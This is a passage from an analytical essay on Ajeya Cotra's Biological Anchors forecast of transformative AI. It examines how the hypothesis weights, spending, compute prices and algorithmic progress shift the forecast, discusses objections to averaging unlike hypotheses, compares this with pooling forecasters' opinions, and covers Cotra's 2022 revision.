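The hand calculation for 2050 is easy to repeat with other weights and for other years. Each row below keeps the catch-all's weight unchanged and divides the remaining weight among the six hypotheses. The last column gives the year in which the probability reaches 50%.

| Weights | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 28% | 52% | 80% | 2048 |
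| All on the medium-horizon hypothesis | 27% | 53% | 83% | 2048 |
| Equal | 30% | 53% | 80% | 2048 |

These figures put transformative AI earlier than Cotra's spreadsheet does, which gives an 18% chance by 2036 and a median of 2052 or 2053, so the differences between rows are more informative than the figures themselves.

Alexander is right about the median. The lifetime hypothesis needs about 6.5 orders of magnitude less computation than the medium-horizon one, and the evolution hypothesis about 6.5 more. The short-horizon hypothesis needs about 3.5 less and the long-horizon one about 3.5 more. Multiplying each distance by its weight shows how hard each hypothesis pulls:

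- Towards less computation: 5 × 6.5 (lifetime) + 20 × 3.5 (short-horizon) + 10 × 1 (genome) = 112.5.
- Towards more computation: 15 × 3.5 (long-horizon) + 10 × 6.5 (evolution) = 117.5.

Cotra gives the low-compute and high-compute hypotheses almost equal total weight, because she gives more weight to evolution than to lifetime but more to short horizons than to long ones. Equal weights are also nearly balanced, so her forecast changes little when she checks it against them.

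The cancelling is less reliable for early dates. In 2036 the affordable amount is well below most of the medians, so the forecast depends on how much probability each distribution has in its lower tail. With a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude instead of 4.5, Cotra's weights give 24% by 2036, the medium-horizon hypothesis alone gives 19%, and equal weights give 28%. The same change leaves all three between 55% and 57% for 2050. Cotra's published forecast of 18% by 2036 suggests that her distributions have thinner lower tails than the wide bell curves, so the figures from the narrower curves may better show how much the weights matter for that date.

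The lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses have 25 of the 90 points of weight but supply about half of the probability for 2036. The long-horizon and evolution hypotheses also have 25 points. They supply almost none of the probability for 2036, but they account for half of the 20% chance that no one can afford the training run by 2100. Dropping all four hypotheses keeps the median but removes most of the reasons to expect a very early or very late date.

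### Weights that lean one way

Alexander's test replaces a balanced set of weights with the centre of that set, so the effects of the changes on either side cancel out. People who disagree with Cotra about the hypotheses usually think she put too much weight on one side, and changing the weights to match their view would move the forecast.

A sceptic whom Cotra considered reasonable doubts the long-horizon hypothesis, which raises evolution's weight to 57%. The other five hypotheses keep their old proportions to one another. An optimist might instead think that learning to predict what comes next takes up most of the computation in training, and so put 60% on the short-horizon hypothesis, leave lifetime at 5%, and reduce the other four to 25% in total.

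| Weights | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic: 57% on evolution | 13% | 31% | 63% | 2068 |
| Cotra's | 28% | 52% | 80% | 2048 |
| Optimist: 60% on short-horizon | 40% | 64% | 88% | 2040 |
| All on lifetime | 68% | 85% | 96% | 2030 |

The sceptic and the optimist share all of Cotra's assumptions about prices, budgets and algorithms, but their medians are 28 years apart. Kokotajlo kept her other inputs, replaced only her distribution of compute requirements with one he found reasonable, and got a median of around 2030. In the table, a median that early requires near certainty in the lifetime hypothesis, although he could also have changed the hypotheses' distributions rather than just their weights.

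According to Epoch AI's visual guide, Cotra thought the effective horizon was the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast. The effect of changing the weights supports this view. Putting all the weight on the short-horizon hypothesis gives a 71% probability of transformative AI by 2050, while putting it all on the long-horizon hypothesis gives 33%.

So the weights matter a good deal, and the published forecast is insensitive to them only in the sense that Cotra's happen to balance. Alexander thought the average might agree with the most plausible hypothesis because the method worked as intended, or by luck. We can't tell which from the arithmetic, because a forecaster who found the medium-horizon hypothesis most plausible, and worried equally about being wrong in both directions, would have chosen weights much like Cotra's.

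### The aggressive and conservative versions

Cotra put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 18%, but she thought anything from about 2% to about 45% could be defended.

| | By 2036 | Median | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most conservative | 2% | about 2090 | 60% |
| Best guess | 18% | 2050 | 80% |
| Most aggressive | 45% | about 2040 | 90% |

Changing the weights alone would produce the 2036 range of 2% to 45% only if the weights were extreme. In the hand calculation, which already gives high probabilities, reaching 45% requires putting nearly all the weight on the short-horizon hypothesis or a large share on the lifetime hypothesis. Reaching 2% requires putting nearly all the weight on the evolution hypothesis.

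Other inputs also have to change to bring the probability for 2036 down to 2%, and Cotra gave ranges for those too. For example, her conservative forecast for the cost of the largest training run of 2025 was $300 million instead of $1 billion. That change alone lowers the probability by only about three percentage points. Combined with the sceptic's weights, it gives 11%, so reaching 2% would also take slower growth in budgets, slower falls in prices, slower progress in algorithms, or a larger catch-all.

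Cotra's aggressive median is 2040, the same as the optimist's, so changing the weights alone can move the median that early. Her conservative median of 2090 is more than twenty years later than the sceptic's.

### What the tournament forecasters changed

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting tournament, tested the other half of the model with questions about the price of computation, the cost of the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of image-recognition training. For each question, Hadshar used the median answer of 31 or 32 superforecasters.

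| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4e17 | 7e17 (for 2024) |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million (for 2024) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

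The probability of transformative AI by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, and the median moved from 2050 to about 2090. Even the superforecasters' most aggressive answers gave a median of about 2065, and their most conservative ones gave a probability of only 31% by 2100.

Hadshar found that the growth of spending made the biggest difference, followed by the price of computation. In the hand calculation, the largest training run of 2050 costs about $275 million under the superforecasters' inputs and $510 billion under Cotra's. The lower spending reduces the computation that run can buy by 3.3 orders of magnitude, while the superforecasters' slower fall in prices reduces it by only 0.9.

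The tournament shows what the model forecasts if budgets are small, but it is poor evidence that they will be. By 2023 the largest known training run had cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024. At recent prices, Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP would cost roughly half a billion dollars, more than their trend implies for 2050. Some of the gap between the tournament's prices and Cotra's is because the tournament asked about retail prices, while Cotra was thinking of what large companies pay.

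The comparison kept Cotra's distribution of compute requirements, including the weights. Hadshar warned that the model is very sensitive to this distribution, and that even the tournament's inputs are consistent with very early dates if the requirement is low enough. In the hand calculation, the superforecasters' inputs give a 63% chance of transformative AI by 2050 if the lifetime hypothesis gets all the weight, and 4% if the evolution hypothesis does. The "2090" therefore depends on both their budgets and Cotra's weights.

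### Algorithmic progress

Alexander thought that differences between horizons matter little over twelve orders of magnitude compared with algorithmic progress, which compounds. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms make training about 1.3 to 1.4 times as efficient each year. Epoch AI's estimate is 3 times a year, according to a 2025 report card by John Crox that Astral Codex Ten cites.

Effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 that Cotra and Davidson expected. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of that gap. Most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which Cotra's model left out.

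Cotra's estimate was too low partly because it relied on the AlexNet measurements. Astral Codex Ten reports later research in which the measured speed of progress differs by an order of magnitude between tasks. Progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and fast on hard ones, such as pushing the frontier of AI.

The difference between 1.4 and 3 times a year adds up to 3.5 orders of magnitude in about eleven years. That is the distance between the short- and medium-horizon hypotheses, so on a scale of decades Alexander's comparison looks right. But in Cotra's model, a faster rate does surprisingly little by itself. The table changes one input at a time and keeps her weights:

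| Change | By 2036 | By 2050 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 52% | 2048 |
| Superforecasters' prices | 26% | 46% | 2056 |
| Superforecasters' spending | 14% | 30% | 2068 |
| Algorithms improve 3 times a year, up to Cotra's limits | 33% | 53% | 2048 |
| Algorithms improve 3 times a year, without limits | 62% | 91% | 2034 |

This is because Cotra capped the total improvement under each hypothesis. If the improvement is threefold each year, a limit of two orders of magnitude is reached in about four years and a limit of five in about ten and a half. Most hypotheses reach their limits by 2050 even at her slower rates, so faster progress brings the improvement forward without adding to it. Similarly, in the tournament comparison, the results did not change significantly when Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to about 2.7 years.

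Alexander wrote that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. This holds only if the correction covers the limits on total progress as well as the rate. The limits do look too tight, since six years at 3 times a year is a factor of about 730, already more than the hundredfold total that Cotra allowed under the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses. But removing them altogether goes too far, because the median for the lifetime hypothesis would then be about 2e21 FLOP by 2034, some fifty times less than AlphaStar used. A realistic correction would land between the last two rows.

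Crox reran Davidson's version of the model and got a median of 2030, thirteen years earlier than the original 2043. That version also lets AI speed up AI research, and Crox replaced the other inputs along with the algorithmic one, so the thirteen-year difference doesn't measure the effect of algorithms alone.

Assumptions about spending and algorithms can each move the median by more than a decade, and so can unbalanced weights. The price of computation moves it less, at least within the range the superforecasters covered. Swapping one balanced set of weights for another moves it least.

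### One number for each trend

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, called the forecast overconfident because variables such as the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms were "static singular values". He would have used distributions that change over time.

Alexander agreed, and thought that distributions would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which might have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial. He noted that the model gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as today's typical median forecast.

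How much this would have helped depends on the distributions. For example, an even spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude around Cotra's central estimate of algorithmic progress would have raised the probability for 2030 in the hand calculation only from 15.6% to 16.4%.

If Cotra had instead given even odds to her own assumptions and to progress of 3 times a year without limits, the probability for 2030 would have been 25%. Readers could not see this possibility from the single value she used, and a narrow distribution around that value would not have shown it either. She would have reached 25% only if she had taken seriously a rate more than twice the one she chose.

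## Objections to averaging hypotheses that differ in kind

Cotra's forecast combines claims about a child's brain, a genome, scaled-up neural networks and 600 million years of animal life. Some critics thought such different claims should not be averaged, whatever their weights.

The justification for adding them is the law of total probability. For any event E, such as someone being able to afford the training run by 2050, and any hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on:

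P(E) = Σ P(Hᵢ) × P(E if Hᵢ is true)

This is a theorem, and it holds if exactly one of the hypotheses is true and the forecaster estimates each probability of E assuming the corresponding hypothesis is true. The dinner guest fits these conditions because she either takes the train or drives, never both. The hypotheses don't have to resemble each other, so a difference in kind is not an objection by itself. They also don't have to name every possibility, since the catch-all covers the rest.

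Several of Cotra's hypotheses might be true at once. Cotra described the weight outside the catch-all as the probability that "at least one hypothesis is correct", which suggests that more than one could be. Her spreadsheet uses similar wording where users enter weights, then rescales their entries to total 100%. Several hypotheses can also be right if each counts as right whenever a successful run falls within its range, because the ranges overlap. With the widths used in the hand calculation, a run of 1e33 FLOP is within one standard deviation of the medians of the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon hypotheses. If all three count as right, the weights could properly add up to more than 100%.

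Cotra's stricter definition avoids this problem by treating the minimum requirement as a number drawn from only one hypothesis's distribution. The distributions can then include many of the same numbers.

### Routes that could all work

The six hypotheses look more like routes than rival claims. A company could train one model on short examples and another on long ones, and both might succeed. Suppose there are two independent routes to transformative AI, each with a 50% chance of being ready by 2040. The probability of having transformative AI by then depends on how the routes are related:

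| Relationship between the routes | Calculation | Probability by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Only one is real, with equal odds for each | 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 50% | 50% |
| Either is enough | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 | 75% |
| Both are needed | 0.5 × 0.5 | 25% |

The Biological Anchors report combines its hypotheses in a weighted mixture, which is correct only if exactly one of them is right. If meeting the compute requirement of either of two hypotheses would be enough for transformative AI, the forecast date is the earlier of their two dates. If both requirements must be met, it is the later one.

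Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, built a forecast on the last row. They listed ten things that all have to happen, including cheap robots and the absence of a major war, and gave each a probability between 16% and 95%, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The product is 0.4%. They knew that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a small answer and that the method fails if it leaves out parallel routes, but they argued that their steps were generic enough to cover any route.

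Cotra answers the routes objection with her definition of a weight, which counts only the route that works with the least computation. The weights therefore already include the chance that any one of the routes is enough. Treating them as the chances that six independent routes work would be a mistake, and it would lower the forecast. The six contributions to the 2050 total add up to 52%, but combining them as independent chances gives 43%, because each is a share of a single total and so is too small to be the chance that a separate route works.

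However, the definition still requires a difficult judgment from the forecaster, because the smallest of several uncertain amounts tends to fall below the median estimate for any one of them. Suppose two independent routes each have a median requirement of 1e31 FLOP and a standard deviation of 4.5 orders of magnitude. Each has a 29% chance of needing less than about 3.5e28 FLOP, so there is a 50% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.71²). The median for the smaller requirement is therefore almost 300 times lower than the median for either route.

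Cotra estimated each distribution by imagining one way of training, then used it to represent a broad family of methods. This overestimates the compute requirement unless the forecaster also lowers the distributions or moves weight to the hypotheses that require less compute. In the example, the error is about 2.5 orders of magnitude, which shifts the forecast by about 17 percentage points near 2050. The error would be smaller for Cotra's hypotheses, because routes that share an obstacle tend to have high requirements together, and a second route doesn't help if it always needs the same amount of compute as the first. She may have allowed for this when she set the weights, but she didn't say by how much.

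### Multiplying instead of adding

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020, had a more basic objection. He called Cotra's approach "ecumenical" because it gives some weight to several frameworks that contradict one another. He found this humble and pragmatic but thought it wasted information, because the frameworks are all supposed to measure the same thing and a forecaster should therefore require them to agree. In Bayesian reasoning, he wrote, you combine several uncertain measurements of one value by multiplying their distributions point by point and rescaling the result to total 100%.

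For two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the result is another bell curve. Its mean is an average that gives each measurement a weight of 1/σ², so the more precise one counts for more:

μ = (μ₁/σ₁² + μ₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If two equally good thermometers read 36 and 38 degrees, the best estimate is 37, and it is more precise than either reading. Roodman pointed out that combining measurements this way can give a strange result when they are far apart. The estimate can fall between them, at a value that is improbable under each measurement but the least unlikely given both. For example, multiplying the lifetime distribution, which has a median of 1e28 FLOP, by the evolution distribution, which has a median of 1e41, gives a median of about 3e34.

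Multiplying all six gives a median of about 2e34 FLOP, close to the mixture's. But the standard deviation is only 1.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 5.7 for the mixture. These are the resulting probabilities if one of the six hypotheses is right, with the multiplied version using the medium-horizon hypothesis's rate of algorithmic progress:

| Rule | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
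| Adding with Cotra's weights | 30% | 57% | 83% |
| Multiplying | 10% | 70% | over 99% |

Multiplying turns six vague and conflicting estimates into near certainty by 2100. That would be reasonable if the six were measurements of the same quantity, each with its own small error, but readers who discussed the review objected that they are not. The short-horizon and long-horizon hypotheses can't both describe the transformative model that takes the least compute to train, so it makes no sense to require them to agree.

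In the dinner guest example, 7:30 is the only arrival time possible by both train and car. Multiplying the two distributions therefore makes it certain that the guest arrives then, although the host knows the chance is 40%.

One reader suggested that Cotra's method is a form of Bayesian model averaging, a standard technique that weights each model by the probability that it is the right one. That is a fair description of the formula, but statisticians normally base the weights on how well each model predicted some data. Cotra's procedure does this only through its small penalty for amounts of computation already tried.

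Roodman raised his rule to encourage people to ask how the frameworks could be reconciled, not to have it applied mechanically. To reconcile them, he proposed a single framework with two levels of training. The lower level is the training of one network, or the learning that an animal does as it grows up. The upper level is the search for a good learner, which evolution did by natural selection and AI researchers do by trying out designs. Each step of the search requires a full round of learning at the lower level.

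On this view, the lifetime and evolution hypotheses aren't rivals, because they describe different levels of the same process. Total computation is the computation in one lifetime, about 1e24 FLOP, times the number of lifetimes the search takes, so the six hypotheses differ only in that number. The short-horizon median corresponds to 10 million lifetimes, the medium-horizon median to 30 billion and the evolution median to 1e17. In one discussion of the report, a reader passed on a guess that researchers would need only 10 to 100 rounds, or 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP.

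This is clearer, but it still requires weights. Someone has to spread probability over 17 orders of magnitude of possible searches, and there is no more data for that than for the original hypotheses. Roodman's total also covers a search for designs that researchers carry out over many years and many small experiments, whereas Cotra's requirement covers one final run. In her model, the results of that search show up as algorithmic progress, so a forecaster who adopted the two-level total and kept her halving times would count some of the search twice.

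### Errors that all the hypotheses share

Multiplying distributions also assumes that their errors are independent, which is far from true here. Cotra used the same distribution for the model's computation per second in the genome hypothesis and all three neural network hypotheses. That distribution starts from an estimate of the brain's computation that she adapted from a report by Joe Carlsmith, and the lifetime hypothesis uses the same estimate. Even the evolution hypothesis depends on similar reasoning, since its estimate of 10,000 FLOP per second for a worm comes from counting about 7,500 synapses.

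In the neural network hypotheses, an error in the estimate counts almost twice. A model that performs ten times as much computation also has ten times as many parameters, and it needs about 6 times as many training examples (10^0.8). The total therefore rises by a factor of about 63, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. The other hypotheses rise by one order of magnitude, assuming the error is in how much each synapse computes. The hand calculation gives these results with Cotra's weights:

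| The brain's computation | Probability by 2050 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times less than Cotra assumed | 63% | 2041 |
| As Cotra assumed | 52% | 2048 |
| Ten times more | 41% | 2059 |

Changing the weights evenly on high and low hypotheses has effects that offset each other, but nothing offsets an error that moves all the requirements in the same direction.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the error is much larger than a factor of ten. They estimate that the brain performs 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP per second, five to six orders of magnitude above Cotra's figure, based on research that found single neurons to be computationally complex. Raising Cotra's figure by five orders of magnitude raises the neural network requirements by nine, and the forecast for 2050 drops from 52% to about 9%. The best reason to doubt an estimate that high is that models matched people at perceptual tasks with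 far less computation than it implies.

All six hypotheses also depend on a rule for converting biological quantities into engineering ones. Paul Christiano, one of the report's technical advisers, had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. The inventions used about 10 to 1,000 times more energy to run and about 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture. Cotra treated the brain's computation per second like the energy needed to run an invention, and a lifetime's computation like the energy needed to manufacture one. This is partly why she raised the first by a factor of ten and the second by a factor of a thousand. A later defender of her report admitted that the evidence for gaps of similar size across fields was an eight-page document, and called this support "very small and fragile".

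None of this makes the addition wrong, because the law of total probability doesn't require the estimates under different hypotheses to be independent. Each of Cotra's distributions is also already wide, partly because the brain's computation is uncertain. But the shared estimate of that computation matters when someone treats agreement among the hypotheses as confirmation. If transformative AI were affordable by 2060 under four of the six hypotheses, that would not be four independent pieces of evidence, because one mistake about synapses could invalidate all four results.

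### Methods and totals

The neural network hypotheses describe a way of training, with a model size, a number of parameters and a length for each example. The lifetime and evolution hypotheses give only a total amount of computation, and Cotra noted that neither specifies the model's size. The evolution total could be used to train a model a hundred times as large as her brain-sized one, a smaller model on far more data, or a model that grows during training, as animals' brains grew during evolution.

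A mixture can combine hypotheses that differ in kind because each one ends in a distribution over the same unit, FLOP. It is harder to estimate each distribution as if its hypothesis were true. If a hypothesis specifies a method, the forecaster can calculate how many FLOP the method would need. But a hypothesis that gives only a total taken from biology leaves nothing more to calculate, so the forecaster has to decide what else would be true in a world where that total was the best guide.

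Cotra's handling of the evolution hypothesis is loose, because the position of its distribution depends partly on that of a rival hypothesis. She expected designers to need less computation than natural selection, but she didn't move the distribution down, partly because a shift of several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon hypothesis. That seemed strange to her, since anyone who believes the evolution hypothesis expects training methods to do worse than stochastic gradient descent. She also called leaving the distribution alone "an easy fudge" to make up for anything missing from evolution's total. In practice the choice hardly matters, because moving the distribution down by three orders of magnitude adds only about two percentage points to the forecast for 2050.

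A harder version of the objection came up in 2021, in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay. Mark Xu had defended a forecast of this general kind, but he also thought that every algorithm eventually stops benefiting from extra computation. Another participant asked what the neural network hypotheses could mean if he was right about that. Those hypotheses are estimates of how much computation a transformative model would need with 2020 algorithms. If those algorithms stop benefiting from extra computation well before they produce such a model, then either no amount is enough or the amount is astronomically large and unrelated to the size of a brain.

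Xu answered that the requirement is best thought of as a quantity of 2020 FLOP. Later algorithms get more out of each FLOP, so a FLOP in 2035 is worth some number of 2020 FLOP, and that exchange rate rises fairly smoothly even when researchers switch algorithms. The other participant objected that there is no exchange rate if the 2020 algorithm can't match the later one at any realistic scale. One could compare the two by performance, but nobody has a scale for "performance in real life" like the ratings that rank chess players.

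Xu conceded that the main difficulty was estimating the original requirement, and that the estimate might be as wrong as a 1950 estimate of the watts needed for transformative AI. Another participant thought that 1e35 FLOP with 2020 methods would probably be enough, and said that Cotra put the chance at 50%. If it is enough, the hypotheses have a definite meaning. But that view assumes the methods keep scaling, which Xu's account of how algorithms work doesn't support.

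The mixture's catch-all covers the possibility that 2020 neural networks stop scaling too early. The three neural network hypotheses supply 39 of the 52 percentage points in the 2050 calculation, and all 39 would be lost in that case. The evolution hypothesis depends less on scaling, because simulating natural selection doesn't require gradient descent to scale, and a researcher could in principle have done it with the algorithms of 1960. Of the report's estimates, its total comes closest to an amount of computation that would suffice whatever happens to neural networks, provided that someone can also simulate the environment.

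### Whether the result describes anything

If some people arrive at 7:00 and the rest at 11:00, nobody arrives at the average time. Critics sometimes suspect that a forecast combining hypotheses based on a child's learning and on the whole of evolution has the same problem. Cotra's mixture mostly avoids it because her distributions are wide enough to overlap and form a single peak. The median falls within the medium-horizon hypothesis, which she found the most plausible. Near the median, the cumulative probability rises by 1.5 to 2 percentage points a year, so arrival in the decade around 2050 is a real possibility, at 15% to 20%, but still much less likely than arrival outside it.

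A headline of "2050" can suggest more knowledge than the forecast contains. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* called the report the most useful on the subject so far, but doubted that its arguments should reduce uncertainty by much, even for someone who started with no particular view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls models of this type fragile because modest changes in their parameters can shift the date by decades. For example, changing the estimate of the brain's computation by a factor of ten in either direction, a modest change by the standards of the subject, produces medians that span 18 years.

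How far a fragile model should change someone's forecast depends on what they would believe without it. A reader who gives the model a 50% chance of being a sound guide, and would otherwise put the probability of transformative AI by 2050 at 10%, should end up at 28% after seeing Cotra's 46%. This is another weighted mixture, with the whole report as one of its two hypotheses. A reader with no prior view has less to weigh against the report and will move further toward its forecast.

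Karnofsky accepted most of these criticisms and defended the forecast anyway. He agreed that it "acts as if" someone will build transformative AI by brute force in one giant training run, and he thought this unlikely. He expected narrow systems to prove useful first, attract money and data, and gradually become less narrow, with no single master run at the end. He contrasted the forecast with climate models, which estimate every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature and combine them into a prediction. Cotra's model ignores factors that are known today and almost certain to matter, so it can't pinpoint a date. What it can do, in his view, is limit which probabilities are reasonable:

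| By | Karnofsky's own probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

His reasoning for the later dates is that computation will be abundant. By 2060 someone could afford training runs close to the largest anyone has argued for, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems, about as long as between the Apple IIe and his article. By 2100 a single project could match the computation of all animals in history.

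Epoch AI also describes the forecast as an estimate of when transformative AI could arrive by one path, training a single large model, which makes it a "soft upper bound" on the date. To say that transformative AI will probably arrive by the time the long-horizon amount of compute is affordable, a forecaster needs only the 80% chance that this amount or less is enough, and some confidence that people will solve the remaining problems. How the 80% divides among the hypotheses that require less compute is irrelevant, so on this reading most of the objections to averaging unlike hypotheses are much weaker.

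But this reading gives only an upper bound on the date. We can know that a method requiring a lot of compute will be affordable by 2060 without knowing whether one requiring much less will work by 2030. When Karnofsky called a probability above 50% by 2036 hard to sympathise with, he was relying on low weights for the hypotheses that require little compute. He also shifted his estimates towards later dates. He would normally assign a probability of 60% to 65% to something if its failure to happen would be a "mild surprise", but for 2060 he lowered this to 50% because he thought the burden of proof lay with anyone predicting something so dramatic. An upper bound on the date calls for the opposite adjustment.

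Cotra did not present her numbers as a bound either, because she judged that the reasons to expect an earlier or a later date roughly cancel. The difference between a central estimate and an upper bound has become important now that, according to Astral Codex Ten, current views range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Those views make a central estimate of 2050 look too late. They are consistent with an upper bound of 2060, but an early arrival could never have counted against that bound.

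### Combining hypotheses and combining people

The rule for combining rival hypotheses is often confused with the rule for combining several forecasters' opinions. One common way to pool probabilities is the arithmetic method, which averages them. Another is the geometric method, which converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the odds (for two forecasters, the square root of their product), and converts the result back into a probability.

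The arithmetic mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds give similar answers unless a forecaster is very confident. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability of transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2043 at 0.4%. They wrote for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges had probabilities of up to about 45%. The arithmetic mean of 0.4% and 45% is 22.7%. The geometric mean of the corresponding odds, 0.004 and 0.82, is 0.057, which is a probability of 5.4%.

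Arithmetic averaging is the correct method for mutually exclusive hypotheses. If two hypotheses each have a 50% chance of being true, and transformative AI has a probability of 0.4% under one and 45% under the other, its overall probability is 22.7%, by the law of total probability. Geometric averaging would be an error. With Cotra's hypotheses it would give a forecast of 0% in every year, because she gives transformative AI a probability of zero this century under the catch-all, and one zero among the odds makes the whole product zero. Even without the catch-all, if one of the other six hypotheses is right, geometric averaging gives 25% by 2036 and 87% by 2100, instead of the correct 30% and 83%.

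Forecasters' opinions differ from rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, because each opinion is a judgment based on partial information. A combined forecast should therefore depend on how much information the group has in total. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain this with an example from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. Ten advisers each tell President Obama that a raid on Osama bin Laden has a 70% chance of success. If all ten have read the same file, the combined estimate is 70%. If one has satellite images, another has intercepted messages and a third has an informant, their evidence adds up and the estimate should be much higher.

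Suppose ten advisers each put the probability of success at 70%, the odds were even at first, and each adviser's evidence is completely independent. Each adviser's evidence then multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they multiply the odds by about 4,800, and the probability of success is 99.98%. Real groups fall somewhere between this extreme and the one in which all the advisers have the same evidence. In Tetlock's tournaments, pushing a diverse group's forecast further from 50%, for example from 30% down to 15% or 10%, improved accuracy. This amounts to raising the odds to a power of between 2 and 2.6.

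Applying that correction to Cotra's six hypotheses would be a mistake because they aren't advisers, and even if they were, their opinions would all draw on the same estimate of the brain's computation. But other researchers' opinions did influence some of her weights, such as the 20% on the short-horizon hypothesis, so those weights are partly pooled opinions. Cotra pooled the opinions informally. Someone who did it explicitly could first set the weights using a rule suited to pooling expert opinions, then combine the hypotheses with the usual weighted arithmetic average.

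The case for geometric averaging is stronger for combining forecasters, as Epoch AI does. Epoch AI takes a weighted geometric average of the odds from several published timelines and gets 25% by 2030, 57% by 2050 and 88% by 2100. It lists the biological anchors forecast at 8%, 47% and 78% for the same years. This method needs a full curve for every forecaster, including those who gave only two or three numbers. Epoch AI's table has Karnofsky at 24% by 2030, although his own estimate for an early date was "at least 10%" by 2036. The forecasters are also not independent. Karnofsky wrote that his views on dates were largely based on Cotra's analysis, so a pool that includes both counts some of her reasoning twice.

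## How the weights were revised and how newer forecasts combine methods

Cotra changed her mind about the hypotheses within two years. In August 2022 she published a new personal forecast that moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

| | 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability reaches 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| Probability by 2036 | about 15% | about 35% |
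| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| Probability by 2050 | about 50% | about 60% |
| Probability reaches 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

Cotra now gave her 2020 probability of transformative AI by 2036 as 15%, a little below the report's 18%. Moving from 15% to 35% triples the odds, which she took to mean that what she had learned since 2020 was three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

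### Which hypotheses gained weight

The short-horizon hypothesis gained weight, mainly because Cotra had changed her view of what a transformative model must be able to do. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of machine learning research and engineering would be enough. For example, if human researchers would need ten years to work out how to train a model that does science, AI that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year.

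Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. Cotra also thought AI development was easier than other sciences to learn from short examples. There is a lot of code to train on, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, whereas much of the thinking behind a biology experiment is never written down.

The long-horizon hypothesis lost its main support. Cotra had expected a transformative model to need human-like skill at learning new things, which she thought only training on very long examples would produce. She now expected that skill to arrive after AI had sped up AI research. She had seen hardly any evidence since 2020 that training the skill had come to require less compute, so her weights changed because she was forecasting a different target. A reader who rejects the new target has little reason to adopt the new weights.

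One commenter rejected Cotra's argument, which assumes that a shortage of researchers holds AI back. The commenter thought the shortage was of computation. The models that had recently beaten forecasters' expectations combined fairly simple techniques with enormous training runs, and automating the researchers would not have made those runs cheaper.

Cotra also added a hypothesis, on which she put "significant weight", that transformative AI could come from scaling up a language model that predicts the next word to roughly the size of a brain. Developers could train the model further on whole tasks, as long as this added little to the total training computation. Such a model has a horizon of about one second, whereas the short-horizon hypothesis had assumed training examples of between one second and 1,000 seconds, typically about 32. By her formula, cutting the horizon from 32 seconds to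 one lowers the median requirement from 1e31 to about 3e29 FLOP.

Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, had already released a version of the model that listed a scaled-up GPT-3 separately. According to Cotra, this version implied a median of 2040 with her other assumptions unchanged.

### How much of the ten years came from the weights

Cotra gave new numbers for the dates but described the change in weights in words, so readers can only estimate how much of the shift came from the weights. She made other corrections at the same time, including one to the price of computation in 2020. She had underestimated the FLOP a dollar could buy by a factor of almost ten.

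In the hand calculation, the price correction alone moves the median from 2048 to 2043, half of the ten-year shift. Getting the other five years from the weights would require raising the short-horizon hypothesis's weight from 20% to about 50%, while keeping the lifetime hypothesis at 5% and shrinking the other four in proportion. Without the price correction, the short-horizon weight would have to rise to about 70% to produce the full shift.

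The true change was probably smaller than either, because Cotra revised more than these two inputs. She now expected profits from early AI products to attract more research money than the old trends implied, and she expected AI to do part of the research. She was also slightly more confident in her 80% chance that 2020 methods would work at some large but not astronomical scale, because deep learning had not stalled in the two years since.

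In her most aggressive 2020 settings, Cotra put 50% on the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses together and got a median of about 2040. Her best guess in 2022 was therefore close to the earliest median she had considered defensible two years before.

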